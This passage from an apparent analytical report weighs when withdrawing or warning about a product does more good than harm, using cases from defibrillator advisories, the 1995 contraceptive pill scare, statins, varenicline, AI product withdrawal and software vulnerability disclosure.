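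If testing is expensive, ignoring the alarm becomes a sensible third option. *Population-level intervention and information collection in dynamic healthcare policy* describes a model by McCardle with two thresholds. A decision-maker adopts a new technology above the upper threshold, rejects it below the lower one, and gathers information in between. If the two-week test cost as much as five incidents, the company should do nothing when p is below about 5%, test when p is between 5% and 43%, and remove the product immediately when p is higher.

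Information has no value if it can't change what anyone does, a point that *The medium, the message and the measure* makes about health technology. After week 7.8, finding out whether the danger is real can't justify abrupt removal, but it could still help the company decide on the gentler removal or an advisory.

Companies can also describe inaction as waiting for evidence. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of when firms should adopt AI, cites a warning by Adner and Levinthal that only some delays count as options. For a delay to count, the decision-maker needs a credible right to act later, a limit on what it can lose in the meantime, and a real decision to make at the end. A developer with no test under way and no date for a decision gets none of the benefits calculated above.

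The calculation also depends on whether the evidence comes from continued use. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) assumes that society learns about a technology's risks as time passes, however widely people use it, which favours slow adoption. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) assumes that some harms come to light only through use, so faster adoption can be better, particularly if society can reverse it. A developer that can study a fault in the laboratory could suspend the product while it does so, provided the suspension itself does little harm. If the fault appears only in real use, suspending the product also stops the developer from gathering evidence about it.

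Limited use is a possible compromise. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, model a regulator that can require a developer to try a system on a small group before deciding whether to release or withdraw it. They assume the chance of learning something rises quickly with the first few users and more slowly after that. With one plausible setting of their formula, a quarter of the users needed to guarantee an answer would give a 50% chance of getting one. For a product already in wide use, the developer would have to cut off most users to form such a group, which would incur much of the one-off cost.

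### Harms to different people and of different kinds

N(t) adds up harm without regard to who suffers it. At week seven of the example, abrupt removal would prevent about 69 incidents and cause 60. If the product is a mental health assistant, the 69 may be cases of bad advice to some patients, and the 60 may be harms to other patients who lose support they relied on. Someone who thinks the company owes more to the second group, and counts each harm to them as 1.2 incidents, would conclude that inaction is better. At launch, they would have to count each harm as nearly four incidents to reach that conclusion. Disagreements about fairness are therefore most likely to change the decision close to the break-even date.

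Calculating N(t) separately for each group sometimes avoids the choice. WHO considers children, adolescents and pregnant or breastfeeding women the most likely to benefit from iodine tablets, and people over 40 less likely, so it gives the young priority when tablets are scarce. A developer could withdraw a function from the users it endangers and leave it for the rest. This won't work if the product harms people who don't use it. In the model of Guerreiro and colleagues, households can avoid some harms by not buying an AI system, but not those caused by other people's use. A developer that counts only harm to its own customers will underestimate h, and may conclude too early that it is too late to act.

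Some harms have no obvious common unit. Suppose the remaining harm at week four is 115 leaks of private medical records, and removing the product would leave 60 people without support in a crisis. The decision doesn't require knowing exactly how many leaks equal one such loss. Removal is better unless losing support is more than about 1.9 times as bad as a leak. If everyone involved thinks it is at least ten times as bad, they can agree to keep the product without settling on an exact number.

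The same calculation can reveal a judgement people have made without noticing. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* points out that a doctor who treats at a 5% risk of disease in effect counts a missed case as 19 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. A developer that demands 90% certainty before withdrawing a product implies that a needless withdrawal is nine times as bad as failing to withdraw a dangerous one. Hagiwara and colleagues caution that choices such as the monetary value placed on a life can strongly influence the result, and that concern for health equity may change it.

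### Small chances of catastrophe

A very small chance of a very large harm can outweigh everything else in the calculation. At week eight of the example, abrupt removal does about 2.3 incidents more harm than good. But suppose the product, if left in use, might also cause a catastrophe as bad as a million incidents, which removal would prevent. Removal is then the better choice if the chance of catastrophe is above 2.3 in a million. At one in 10,000, the expected net benefit of removal is about 98 incidents. If such a catastrophe has never happened, a developer can't use incident records to determine which of these probabilities is closer to the truth.

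The chance of catastrophe may also hold steady or grow as the incident rate falls, because users can learn to avoid everyday faults while attackers are still learning how to exploit the system. If so, a long delay weakens the case for acting by much less than the fall in ordinary incidents suggests, unless the danger has already spread beyond the developer's reach and r is close to zero.

Waiting for better evidence is also less attractive. The OECD chapter argues that delay can still be useful when nobody knows the probability of a catastrophe, because waiting may reveal it. But waiting helps only if people learn about the danger before the catastrophe happens, and the loss during the wait no longer has the limit that Adner and Levinthal required of an option.

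Removing a product can also cause a catastrophe, for instance if hospitals or power companies depend on it. If a shutdown were as likely as continued use to lead to a disaster of the same size, the two risks would cancel out. To keep the decision from depending on who imagines the larger disaster, a developer should apply the same standard to both risks and ask for a specific account of how each disaster would happen.

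The developer can also look for a response that targets only the catastrophe. By week 16 of the example, the chance of catastrophe would have to exceed 46 in a million to justify abrupt removal. If the danger comes from one function, and disabling it would cause three incidents, a chance above three in a million would justify disabling that function.

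## Drugs and heart implants: when stopping or replacing carries its own risk

Surgeons can count the injuries caused by replacing a heart implant, so implants offer some of the best measurements of the one-time harm from acting on a warning. An implantable defibrillator monitors the heart and gives it an electric shock if a deadly rhythm begins. Its generator, which holds the battery and electronics, sits in a pocket under the skin, and one or more leads usually run from there through a vein into the heart. When a maker finds a flaw in a model that patients already carry, it issues an advisory. Each patient's doctor must then decide whether to replace the device early or leave it in and keep checking it.

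### Defibrillators under advisory

In the autumn of 2005, three patients with serious infections came to a hospital in London, Ontario, within a month. All three had developed the infections after doctors replaced their defibrillators because of an advisory. One died from a complication of the operation to remove the leads. *Complication Rates Associated With ICD Generator Replacement* (Elrod, 2006) reports that these cases prompted a wider study, according to Andrew Krahn, a heart specialist at the hospital.

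That study, *Complications associated with implantable cardioverter-defibrillator replacement in response to device advisories* (2006), covered 17 Canadian centres with 2,915 patients whose devices were under advisory. Between October 2004 and October 2005 the centres replaced 533 of the devices, on average a little over two years after implanting them. During an average follow-up of 2.7 months, 31 of the 533 patients (5.8%) had a major complication and needed another operation, and another 12 had minor complications. Two patients died after surgeons removed infected devices. The centres reported only three malfunctions from the faults under advisory, or 0.1% of the 2,915 devices, and none harmed a patient.

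Comparing 31 complications with three malfunctions slightly overstates the case against replacement, because the devices left in place could still fail for years, whereas most complications of surgery come early. *Outcome of advisory implantable cardioverter-defibrillator replacement* (Gould, Gula and colleagues, 2008) followed 451 replacements from the same period for about a year and found nearly the same rate of reoperation, 5.9%, again with two deaths. The cluster of infections that prompted the first study may also have raised its complication rate slightly, if those patients were among the 533. Even so, the flaw would have had to disable about one in 17 of the remaining devices before failures became as common as major complications.

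Other studies give a wide range of rates. The table combines the Canadian figure with several that Bracke and van Gelder (2015) collected in *Managing patients with advisory defibrillator leads* and one from the Mayo Clinic that HealthDay reported.

| Operation | What the study counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Generators under advisory, 17 Canadian centres | Major complications | 5.8% |
| Generators under advisory, Costea and colleagues | Major complications | 4.1% |
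| Generator only, REPLACE study | Major complications | 4.9% |
| Generator and an additional lead, REPLACE study | Major complications | 12.7% |
| Routine pacemaker generator changes, Danish register | Infections | 2.9% |
| Generators at the Mayo Clinic, mostly routine changes | Complications requiring another procedure | 1.2% |
| Removal of Fidelis leads, Parkash and colleagues | Major complications | 8.1% |

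The Mayo Clinic's rate is about a fifth of the Canadian one, so the case against replacement depends partly on who operates. It may also depend on the year and the type of device. *Device-Related Complications in Transvenous Versus Subcutaneous Defibrillator Therapy During Long-Term Follow-Up* reports on a recent trial of two kinds of defibrillator. Four complications followed 199 generator replacements in patients whose lead lies under the skin, and none followed 39 replacements in patients with conventional leads, which run through a vein. A doctor who relied on the 2006 figure could decide against a replacement that now makes sense.

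Small numbers can also make it unclear whether removing a device is safer than leaving it in. Stanford Health Care describes a study of device advisories among young patients and people born with heart defects. Two of the 89 devices that surgeons removed were defective, and two patients had serious complications, one of them fatal.

An older case involved the Accufix, a pacemaker lead containing a small wire that could break and injure the heart. Bracke and van Gelder report that the response to its advisory caused more fatal complications than the broken wire caused injuries, and that the lead did less damage than originally expected. Some of the operations done in response to the advisory may have prevented injuries, which this comparison doesn't count. According to their review, no study had compared preventive replacement of a working lead with waiting.

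### The failure rate at which replacement pays

Doctors who don't have such a study can still estimate how often a device has to fail before surgery becomes the safer choice. *Management of recalled pacemakers and implantable cardioverter-defibrillators*, by a team led by Mitesh Amin, uses a model to compare patients' survival after immediate replacement with their survival under continued monitoring. The model varies how often the device fails, what happens when it fails, and how often patients die from the operation. Virginia Commonwealth University presented the work as guidance for doctors in *Clinical guidelines for recalled pacemakers and implantable cardioverter-defibrillators developed* (2006).

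For patients who depend on a pacemaker, replacing the device was better in most situations once its failure rate exceeded 0.3%. For patients with a defibrillator, the rate usually had to reach 3%, but about 1% was enough if only one operation in 1,000 was fatal or if the patient's yearly risk of a fatal rhythm was close to 20%. When a patient had a pacemaker for a condition that did not threaten life, most advisories didn't justify an operation.

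The tenfold gap between 0.3% and 3% arises because a pacemaker failure can harm a patient sooner than a defibrillator failure can. Someone whose heart can't keep up a rhythm unaided may collapse as soon as a pacemaker stops. A broken defibrillator does no harm until a dangerous rhythm begins, and a routine check may find the fault first. Bracke and van Gelder estimate that 2–3% of typical defibrillator patients would die each year without a working device. If 3% of leads fail in a year, the chance that a patient has a failed lead and also needs the device to survive that year is below 0.1%.

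Gula, Massel and colleagues (2007), in *Survival rates as a guide to implanted cardioverter-defibrillator replacement strategies*, put the data from the 17 Canadian centres into a similar model. They estimated that 60.38% of patients would be alive after five years with replacement and 60.66% without it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Replacement improved survival at seven years only if at least 1.8% of the devices failed each year. In both models, then, the malfunction rate in the Canadian study, 0.1% so far, was too low to justify routine replacement. Survival was almost the same either way, so the models don't show that replacement was much worse. Most of the harm was from infections and repeat operations, which a survival model counts only if the patient dies.

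Patient Care Online cites a 2006 European survey in which doctors were replacing more than 30% of the devices under advisory, though some replaced none and others replaced all of them.

### Devices that have survived the early failures

A patient whose device has worked for years may gain less from replacing it than a patient with a new one. If the fault is in a part that tends to break soon after implantation, most devices still working years later are sound. The risk of surgery doesn't fall in the same way, and the new device could also have faults that appear early.

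Suppose that 40 of 1,000 new generators contain a bad part, and that half of the bad ones still working fail each year. Replacing all 1,000 at the start would prevent 40 failures and, at the Canadian rate, cause 58 major complications. That would be worthwhile if doctors considered a failure twice as bad as a complication. After three years, 965 generators are still working and only five of them are bad. Replacing them all would prevent five failures and cause 56 complications. With these invented numbers, replacement stops being worthwhile after about six months.

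Leads often show the opposite pattern, failing more as they age, because they bend with every heartbeat and wear out. Bracke and van Gelder note that a bad lead's failure rate takes years to diverge from that of other leads. Fidelis leads, which came under advisory, had a five-year failure rate of 9.1% in a group of 21,500 patients and 16.8% in a Canadian group of 3,126. A patient whose Fidelis lead has lasted three years can't assume the danger has passed. The doctor has to know whether failures become rarer or more common as a device ages, and when an advisory first comes out there may be too little data to tell.

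Waiting until the battery needs changing can also reduce the added risk of replacing a lead. The patient needs surgery then anyway, so a new lead adds only the extra risk of that step. In the REPLACE study, major complications were about eight percentage points more common when surgeons added a lead than when they changed only the generator, although the two groups of patients may have differed. Bracke and van Gelder cite a model of Fidelis patients under 60 in which replacing working leads at the scheduled battery change avoided 21 unplanned failures per 100 patients. They favour this for Fidelis leads, which fail often, but think it may be less useful for the Riata, a more reliable lead also under advisory.

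In the meantime, doctors can reprogram the defibrillator. A damaged lead can produce electrical noise that the device misclassifies as a dangerous rhythm, causing it to shock a conscious patient unnecessarily. One study in the review found that software designed to detect a failing lead cut such shocks by 46%. Reprogramming requires no surgery and still allows replacement later.

Removing an old lead gets harder with time, however, because scar tissue grows around it. In one group of patients whose Fidelis leads had been in place for an average of 28 months or less, surgeons needed special tools such as laser sheaths in 51% of removals. Gould and colleagues also found more complications in patients who had already had several operations on the pocket that holds the generator. Delay can therefore raise the one-time risk of replacing a lead, although surgeons can often avoid the hardest part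 by leaving the old lead in place and adding another.

Delay doesn't appear to have caused most of the harm in the Canadian study. Opening the pocket risks infection whether it is done in the first month or the thirtieth, and a fault that disables one device in 1,000 would rarely justify the operation at either time. Delay matters most for faults that are serious at first and then fade, and for leads that doctors intend to remove.

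### The 1995 pill warning

Drugs can also be most dangerous soon after someone starts taking them. Combined contraceptive pills contain an oestrogen and a progestogen. They raise the risk of blood clots in the veins, which can be fatal if they reach the lungs. On 19 October 1995 the British Committee on Safety of Medicines warned that pills containing either of two newer progestogens, gestodene and desogestrel, carried about twice the clot risk of older pills.

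Clots are most common soon after a woman starts the pill. *Family history of venous thromboembolism is a risk factor for venous thromboembolism*, a Swedish study of 2,311 women with clots, found that pill users' odds of a clot were 3.53 times those of non-users in the first six months and 2.12 times afterwards. *Sex Hormone Supplementation and Cardiovascular Disease Risk* gives relative risks of 4.17 in the first year, 2.98 from one to four years and 2.76 after that. In a study cited by *Combined Oral Contraceptives and the Risk of Thrombosis*, the odds were 12.6 times as high in the first three months and about five times as high after a year.

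Part of the decline may come from a change in who is taking the pill. Women with an undiagnosed tendency to clot are likely to have a clot early and stop taking it, so the women who remain are on average less susceptible. If that explains the whole decline, a woman who has taken the pill safely for five years could stop in response to a warning and restart later without returning to the high early risk. But if starting the pill disturbs the blood for a few months, restarting would expose her to that risk again.

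The absolute risk to an established user is small. According to *Venous thromboembolism in women*, about 5 in 10,000 women who don't take the pill have a clot each year. The Swedish odds, applied to that rate, suggest about 18 clots a year per 10,000 new users and 11 per 10,000 established users. Stopping would prevent about 13 clots a year per 10,000 new users, but only about six per 10,000 established users.

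Stopping the pill can be more dangerous than staying on it if it leads to pregnancy. *Venous thromboembolism in women* gives clot rates of 29 per 10,000 during pregnancy and 300–400 per 10,000 in the period after birth. If those are yearly rates and the second applies for six weeks, a pregnancy carried to birth adds nearly 60 clots per 10,000 women. Stopping for a year would then cause more clots than it prevented if more than about one in ten established users, or one in five new users, gave birth as a result. These are rough estimates based on data from several countries, but they show that when a warning reaches a woman after her riskiest months on the pill, stopping can prevent less harm while the risk from pregnancy stays the same.

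British women received no such calculation. *Social consequences. The 'pill scare'* (Mansour and Szarewski, 1999) describes how the regulator issued its warning before the scientific papers had come out, and how many doctors got its letter only after the media had reported the story. The official advice was to finish the current cycle and then talk to a doctor, but many women stopped at once. The Independent reported figures from BPAS, a charity that carried out 18% of abortions in England and Wales, in which 41% of women had stopped immediately and 61% had not finished their course. If these figures describe BPAS's own patients, they leave out women who switched to another pill without becoming pregnant. Another article in The Independent reported an Office for National Statistics study suggesting that about one in 20 pill users may have stopped because of the warning.

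Del Bono, Francesconi and Best (2011), in *Health information and health outcomes*, used national records to measure the warning's effects. They compared the change between the months before and after October 1995 with the change at the same point a year earlier, to account for seasonal variation. In the five months after the warning, conceptions rose by about 7%, abortions by about 9% and births by 6–7%. About a quarter of the additional conceptions ended in abortion.

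Del Bono and colleagues found no comparable jump after October 1996 or October 1997, which supports the view that the warning was the cause. The effect was largest among younger women, with abortions rising by almost 13% among those under 20. The increase in births was greatest in the most deprived areas. The Independent reported that the overall abortion rate rose from 14.5 per 1,000 women in October 1995 to 16 per 1,000 in June 1996.

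Later evidence mostly supports the research behind the warning, although Del Bono and colleagues call that research "later disproved". *Sex Hormone Supplementation and Cardiovascular Disease Risk* puts the clot risk of pills with desogestrel at 1.46 times that of pills with levonorgestrel, an older progestogen. *A Tale as Old as Time* reports that by the end of 1998, three major studies without funding from the pill's makers had found a higher risk with the newer pills, while three sponsored by the makers had not. The British regulator had therefore identified a real danger, though perhaps a somewhat smaller one than it first appeared. The additional pregnancies resulted from how women heard about the danger and what they did next.

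A similar alarm in France is harder to interpret. After public concern about newer pills in 2012, many women switched from the pill to other methods, including condoms. *A rise in births following contraceptive failure in France* (Bonnet, Blondel and Moreau, 2021) compared surveys of new mothers from 2010 and 2016. The share who had become pregnant while using contraception rose from 7.8% to 10.0%. This increase persisted when the researchers adjusted for the method each woman had used, so the switch between methods doesn't explain it. Abortions rose slightly in 2013 and then fell.

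### The bodily effects of stopping

Stopping a drug can cause discontinuation effects as well as remove its benefit. The studies of the British warning counted pregnancies and abortions, so they provide little evidence of how women felt after stopping mid-cycle. Niemann, Wicherski and colleagues (2024), in *YouTube and the implementation and discontinuation of the oral contraceptive pill*, analysed videos by 158 German-speaking women who had stopped. Of these, 108 described skin problems afterwards and 42 described hair loss, but 87 of the 91 who rated the experience were positive about it. These women chose to stop and to talk about it in public, so women who stop overnight because of a news report may have a worse experience.

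Stopping abruptly is a greater concern with some other drugs, including many antidepressants, where it can cause dizziness, anxiety and other symptoms. Prescriptions of antidepressants to American children and adolescents fell from 4.1 million in 2002–2003 to 2.8 million in 2006–2007, after the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned that the drugs might increase suicidal thoughts. Desai, Good and colleagues (2019) cite these figures in *Varenicline and Nicotine Replacement Use Associated With US Food and Drug Administration*. The figures don't show how many young people suffered discontinuation effects because of the warning, since they don't distinguish patients who stopped overnight from those who reduced the dose gradually or never started.

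### Statins and varenicline

Statins lower cholesterol, which reduces the risk of heart attacks and strokes. In October 2013 the medical journal *The BMJ* published two articles criticizing statins, one of which suggested that the side effects might outweigh the benefits for people at low or intermediate risk. The argument spread to the national news and peaked in March 2014. News coverage triggered what followed, and no regulator had issued a warning.

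In *Impact of statin related media coverage on use of statins* (2016), Matthews, Herrett and colleagues examined the records of general practices covering about 7% of the British population. After the coverage, patients' odds of stopping statins were higher than expected from the earlier trend, by 11% among people without heart disease and 12% among those who already had it. The increase disappeared after six months. They found no such change for glaucoma drugs, which patients also take for years to prevent damage, or for statins when they repeated the analysis with a period 12 months earlier.

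The odds of stopping rose by 23% among people who had taken statins continuously for more than a year, compared with 10% among those who had taken them for less time. Many of the long-term users probably had less reason to worry than new ones, because taking a statin for years without muscle pain is some evidence of tolerating it. Matthews and colleagues suggest that people whose heart attack or high risk score was years in the past may have felt safer stopping treatment.

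Matthews and colleagues estimated that 218,971 more people across the United Kingdom stopped taking statins than would otherwise have done so. They assumed that these people had a 20% risk of a heart attack, stroke or similar event over ten years, and that statins would have cut this risk by 19%. That makes 3.8 additional events for every 100 people who stay off the drug. After allowing for patients who would have died or stopped anyway, they projected 6,372 additional events over ten years if nobody restarted. If 66% restarted within a year and lost no protection, the projection fell to 2,173. These figures are projections rather than counts of events in patients, and they leave out any benefit from avoiding side effects. They also assume that the coverage caused the increase in people stopping.

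The alarm about varenicline, a drug that helps people stop smoking, came from a regulator and was probably mistaken. The FDA approved the drug in May 2006 and warned of suicidal thoughts and aggressive behaviour in November 2007. It followed with a public health advisory in February 2008 and its most prominent type of label warning in July 2009. In 2016 a large trial found no significant increase in psychiatric problems compared with nicotine replacement or a placebo, and the FDA removed the label warning that December.

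In the year after the advisory, the number of patients using varenicline fell by 68.7% in the US veterans' health system, and prescriptions fell by 38% in Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Desai and colleagues estimated that 411,712 more veterans would have received the drug between 2009 and 2016 if its use had stayed at the 2008 level. If about 5% of them would have quit smoking for good because of the drug, 20,544 veterans missed the chance to quit, which might lead to 454 deaths.

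The estimate of deaths is speculative, as Desai and colleagues acknowledge. A British study with two years of follow-up found no difference in mortality between people who used varenicline and those who used nicotine replacement. The veterans' health system also issued its own warnings and restricted prescribing after a hostile hearing in Congress, so the FDA can't have caused the whole decline. Use of nicotine replacement rose by 32% over the same year, which probably made up for part of the loss.

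The statin and varenicline studies show harm from stopping a useful drug or never starting it, but not from delaying a warning. The same news coverage of statins would presumably have frightened patients just as much a few years earlier, and the FDA's warning came only 18 months after it approved varenicline. If delay did harm in the varenicline case, it was the delay in correcting the alarm, which took nine years from the first warning to the removal of the label.

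### Two withdrawals that still helped

Fenoterol and L-tryptophan are the counterexamples, because withdrawing them seems to have helped even after people had died. Asthma deaths in New Zealand fell after fenoterol was withdrawn, and cases of eosinophilia-myalgia syndrome, the disorder linked to L-tryptophan, fell after L-tryptophan was withdrawn. Onakpoya and colleagues cite these declines as evidence that the products had caused the harm. Neither before-and-after comparison had a control group, and better asthma care or more cautious doctors could have contributed to the decline in New Zealand. Still, both declines would be expected if the products were hurting people up to the time they were withdrawn.

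People also lost little by stopping these two products. Patients with asthma could use other inhalers, and L-tryptophan was a supplement that most buyers could do without. In the break-even formula, the harm rate was still high and the one-off cost and fallback risks were low, so even a very late withdrawal could do more good than harm. But women who stopped the pill without using another contraceptive faced a greater clot risk than the one they were trying to avoid. A regulator deciding whether it is too late to withdraw a drug can learn more from what patients will use instead than from how long the drug has been on sale.

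### Implants, drugs and AI systems

The risks of withdrawing or replacing an AI system are closer to those of giving up statins or varenicline than to those of replacing a defibrillator. Users lose something that was helping them, and the resulting harm may appear much later, when nobody connects it with the withdrawal. Replacing a hosted model requires no surgery, so it carries no equivalent risk of infection. The old version also doesn't grow into its surroundings as a defibrillator lead does, although customers may build other software around it.

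The argument from early failures applies poorly to AI models. A generator that has worked for three years probably never had the bad part. But a fault in an AI model is present in every copy from the start, and a year without incidents may only mean that nobody has yet typed the request that triggers it.

There may still be AI products whose harms fall mainly on new users, as clots do. People who react badly to a companion chatbot might do so in the first weeks and then leave or learn to use it differently. In that case the developer could close the product to new users and let established users continue, much as a doctor can stop prescribing a drug to new patients but keep prescribing it to those who have tolerated it for years.

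Doctors can also decide patient by patient, so the same advisory can justify surgery for someone who depends on a pacemaker but not for someone with a defibrillator. The developer of a hosted model often changes it for everyone at once and may not know who depends on it. If the weights are downloadable, each person or company running a copy decides what to do, and their decisions may vary as widely as those of the doctors in the European survey.

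AI developers can often combine a repair with a change they had already planned. A heart patient may wait years for the next battery change, but a new version of a model may be only weeks away, and customers will have to test it anyway. If the fault is minor, waiting for that release could avoid a second disruption with little harm. Waiting would be hard to defend if the fault were injuring people every day.

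The effects of a warning about an AI system will be harder to measure than those of a drug warning. Del Bono and colleagues could detect the effect of the pill warning because Britain registers every birth, and Matthews and colleagues could follow statin users because general practices record every prescription they issue. An AI developer can see that a customer has stopped sending requests, but not what the customer did instead.

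## Software flaws: when a warning also informs attackers

Disclosing a software flaw, unlike a fault in a defibrillator, can make it more dangerous, because attackers read the same advisory as the people who need protection. Attackers can also compare the program before and after the patch to see which lines changed, and often work out how to break into machines that still run the old version.

A warning about a software flaw can therefore raise the harm rate. In the break-even formula, r is the share of the remaining harm that a response prevents, and here it can fall below zero, at least for a while. Delay can increase this risk, because over the years more machines come to run the flawed code and some will never receive a patch. But delay can also reduce it, because attackers may find the flaw themselves in the meantime and then learn little from the warning.

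### From private report to installed patch

Security researchers try to limit the damage through coordinated disclosure. Whoever finds a flaw reports it privately to the software's maker, and both keep it secret until a patch is ready. This period of secrecy is called an embargo, and the two sides have to agree when it ends. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) advises people who maintain open-source software, whose code anyone can read, to answer a report quickly even if they have nothing to say yet. It adds that private advisories on GitHub, where many projects keep their code, have no field for a disclosure date, so the maintainer and the reporter must arrange one themselves.

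During the embargo, the maker finds the cause of the flaw, then writes and tests a patch. On the agreed day, it publishes the patch with an advisory that includes a CVE number, which identifies the flaw in a public catalogue. Machines remain vulnerable until their administrators install the patch.

The maker may also give the patch to a few companies before the public release. A company that hosts a million websites can then protect all of them before most attackers know the flaw exists. But each additional recipient could leak it, so the maker has to limit the number, and smaller companies will learn of the flaw at the same time as the attackers.

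Some open-source maintainers put the fix into an ordinary update and disclose the flaw much later. Machines that update automatically are then protected before the flaw becomes public. But administrators who install only urgent updates have no reason to install this one quickly, and a skilled attacker who follows changes to the code may realise that it fixes a flaw. A long gap between the update and the disclosure gives that attacker more time to exploit the flaw on machines without the update.

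### When to install a patch

Installing a patch has its own risks, since it may crash a system or clash with other software. Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002), in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, expressed the administrator's choice as a formula. The administrator should install the patch at the earliest time t when:

p_fail(t)·e_recover + e_patch ≤ p_breach(t)·e_breach

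On the left, p_fail is the chance that the patch is faulty, e_recover is the cost of recovering from a faulty patch, and e_patch is the cost of installing it. On the right, p_breach is the chance of a break-in if the administrator doesn't install the patch, and e_breach is the cost of recovering from one. The chance of a faulty patch falls with time, because other people install it and report problems. The chance of a break-in rises, at least at first, as attackers build and share tools.

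To estimate p_fail, Beattie and colleagues examined 136 entries from the CVE catalogue from 1999 to 2001. They set aside 24 that had no patch. Software makers had revised or pulled the patches for 20 of the other 112 entries, or 18%. Half of the 20 problems came to light within 17.5 days of the patch's release, and the slowest took 500 days. Some of these patches did little damage. One from Microsoft counted as faulty for six months, although it was harmless until a later update conflicted with it.

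The discovery of faulty patches slowed noticeably about 10 days after release and again at about 30 days, so Beattie and colleagues suggested installing patches at one of those two times. They had no usable figures for p_breach, the probability of a breach in their formula, so their advice rests only on the risk of a faulty patch.

The formula finds only the first date on which patching is better than never patching, which may not be the best date. To find the best date, an administrator has to compare the benefits and risks of waiting longer. In the 2002 data, waiting 17.5 days would have cut the chance of a faulty patch from 18% to about 10%, because 10 of the remaining 102 patches still had undiscovered problems. If a break-in costs five times as much as a faulty patch, that wait is worthwhile only if the chance of a break-in during it is below about 1.6%.

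Some administrators could meet that condition in 2002. Earlier research cited by Beattie and colleagues had found that exploitation peaked long after a patch came out. Even then, an exposed machine with months-old flaws might last only days before someone broke in. Attackers now often start before the patch exists, so a standard wait of 10 or 30 days is outdated for a machine connected to the internet. The formula still works with current numbers. A hospital might reasonably delay a patch for an isolated machine that keeps patients alive, because a break-in is unlikely and a crash could be fatal.

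Waiting to install patches also works only if a minority do it, because if everyone waited, nobody would discover the faulty ones. Beattie and colleagues mention this problem in a footnote.

### How attacks change after a notice

Whether a notice helps depends partly on whether attackers already knew about the flaw. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, estimated how often attackers targeted secret flaws, public flaws without a patch, and flaws with a patch. On average, flaws with a patch attracted the most attacks. After the analysis accounted for the time since publication and since the patch, releasing a patch for an already public flaw reduced attacks, although they slowly rose again, while releasing one for a previously unknown flaw brought a spike in attacks, followed by a gradual decline.

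The spike is what one would expect if attackers learn from patches. But attacks on secret flaws rose slowly until publication and then fell rapidly, which is harder to reconcile with the fear that publicity helps attackers. Perhaps administrators protected their systems once they knew about the flaws, or attackers moved on to flaws that nobody was watching.

The study measured attacks, and many attacks on a patched flaw fail because the target has already installed the patch. Let k be the number of attacks after the notice divided by the number before it, and let u be the share of machines still unprotected. If attackers choose targets without knowing which have the patch, break-ins are multiplied by k × u, and r equals 1 − k × u. The table gives k × u for some invented values. A value above 1 means more break-ins than before the notice.

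| Attacks after the notice | 80% unprotected | 30% unprotected | 5% unprotected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| Three times as many | 2.4 | 0.9 | 0.15 |
| Ten times as many | 8 | 3 | 0.5 |

If attacks increase tenfold, break-ins fall below their earlier level only once 90% of machines have the patch. Giving large hosting companies the patch early helps because it reduces the share of unpatched machines before attacks increase. The first days after a notice can be worse than silence even if the following year is much better, so whether the notice helps overall depends on how long attackers would otherwise have been unaware of the flaw.

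If attackers already use the flaw widely, k stays close to 1 and every installed patch helps. A maker that has kept such a flaw secret for months has already allowed a lot of harm, but it has less to lose from publishing than it had at the start. It can't reasonably cite the danger of informing attackers as a reason to stay silent.

### Deadlines for the maker

A software maker that faces no deadline may take too long to release a patch, because its customers bear most of the losses from break-ins. Arora, Telang and Xu modelled this problem in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (2008). A body acting in the public interest learns of a flaw and decides how long to keep it secret, and the maker then decides when to release a patch. The maker weighs the cost of developing the patch quickly against only the share of customers' losses that it bears, so it usually releases the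 patch later than would be best for society.

The public body can correct this by shortening the period of secrecy. Disclosure without a patch would increase customers' losses and therefore the maker's, so the maker works faster to avoid it. Sometimes the best deadline leads the maker to release the patch on the day of disclosure. Extending the deadline doesn't always produce a better patch. If some users can protect themselves with a workaround, such as switching off the affected function, the public body has more leverage over the maker and should shorten the period further.

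A disclosure deadline works only if the software's maker can speed up its work on a patch. A large company can move engineers from other projects, but a handful of volunteers may have nobody to move, and a strict deadline may then lead to a bad patch or a public flaw with no patch. This approach also depends on how soon attackers would find the flaw on their own. If they would find it within weeks, a long embargo protects nobody after that.

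### Attacks that begin before the patch

Attackers have become much faster at exploiting software flaws. Mandiant, a Google company that investigates break-ins, put the mean time from a patch's release to the first known attack at 63 days in 2018. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates that by 2025 the first known attack came, on average, seven days before the patch.

A negative mean doesn't show that most flaws follow this pattern. If attackers first used nine flaws 10 days after the patch and a tenth flaw 160 days before it, the mean would also be minus seven days. The figure covers only exploited flaws, and spies who keep a flaw secret for months can lower it a lot. VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited flaws, found that in 2025 attackers had used 29% of them on or before the day of publication. The first known attacks on the other 71% came later.

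Both figures depend on when investigators noticed an attack, so the true share of early attacks is probably higher. Even so, neither supports a general rule of publishing at once or keeping quiet. A maker with evidence of attacks should assume the flaw is no longer secret and tell users about any workaround, even if the patch is unfinished. If it has no such evidence, an embargo may still protect its users, but for a shorter time than in 2018, and the maker shouldn't treat a lack of alerts as proof that nobody else knows about the flaw.

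### PHP2Shell: two years without a fix

In October 2026, software makers, hosting companies and governments had to make these decisions within a few days about two flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. The flaws, together nicknamed PHP2Shell, were in how PHP manages memory and handles errors, and they could let an attacker run commands on a server without logging in.

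Similar attacks had a long history. *A tale of two PHP remote vulnerabilities* (2026), by Calif, the security firm that reported the first working attack, describes a related flaw from 2004. Stefan Esser, the researcher who found it, considered it so serious that he kept his attack code private. Two companies eventually developed their own attack code.

A developer working for The PHP Foundation noticed the first signs of the new problem in 2024 while fixing another issue found by an external audit, according to the foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). PHP's security team could imagine an attack but couldn't find a way to carry one out. Each possible fix had a drawback, such as breaking older programs or requiring changes to many third-party extensions. The team made decisions by consensus and had few people who understood this part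 of the code, so work stalled and restarted for months.

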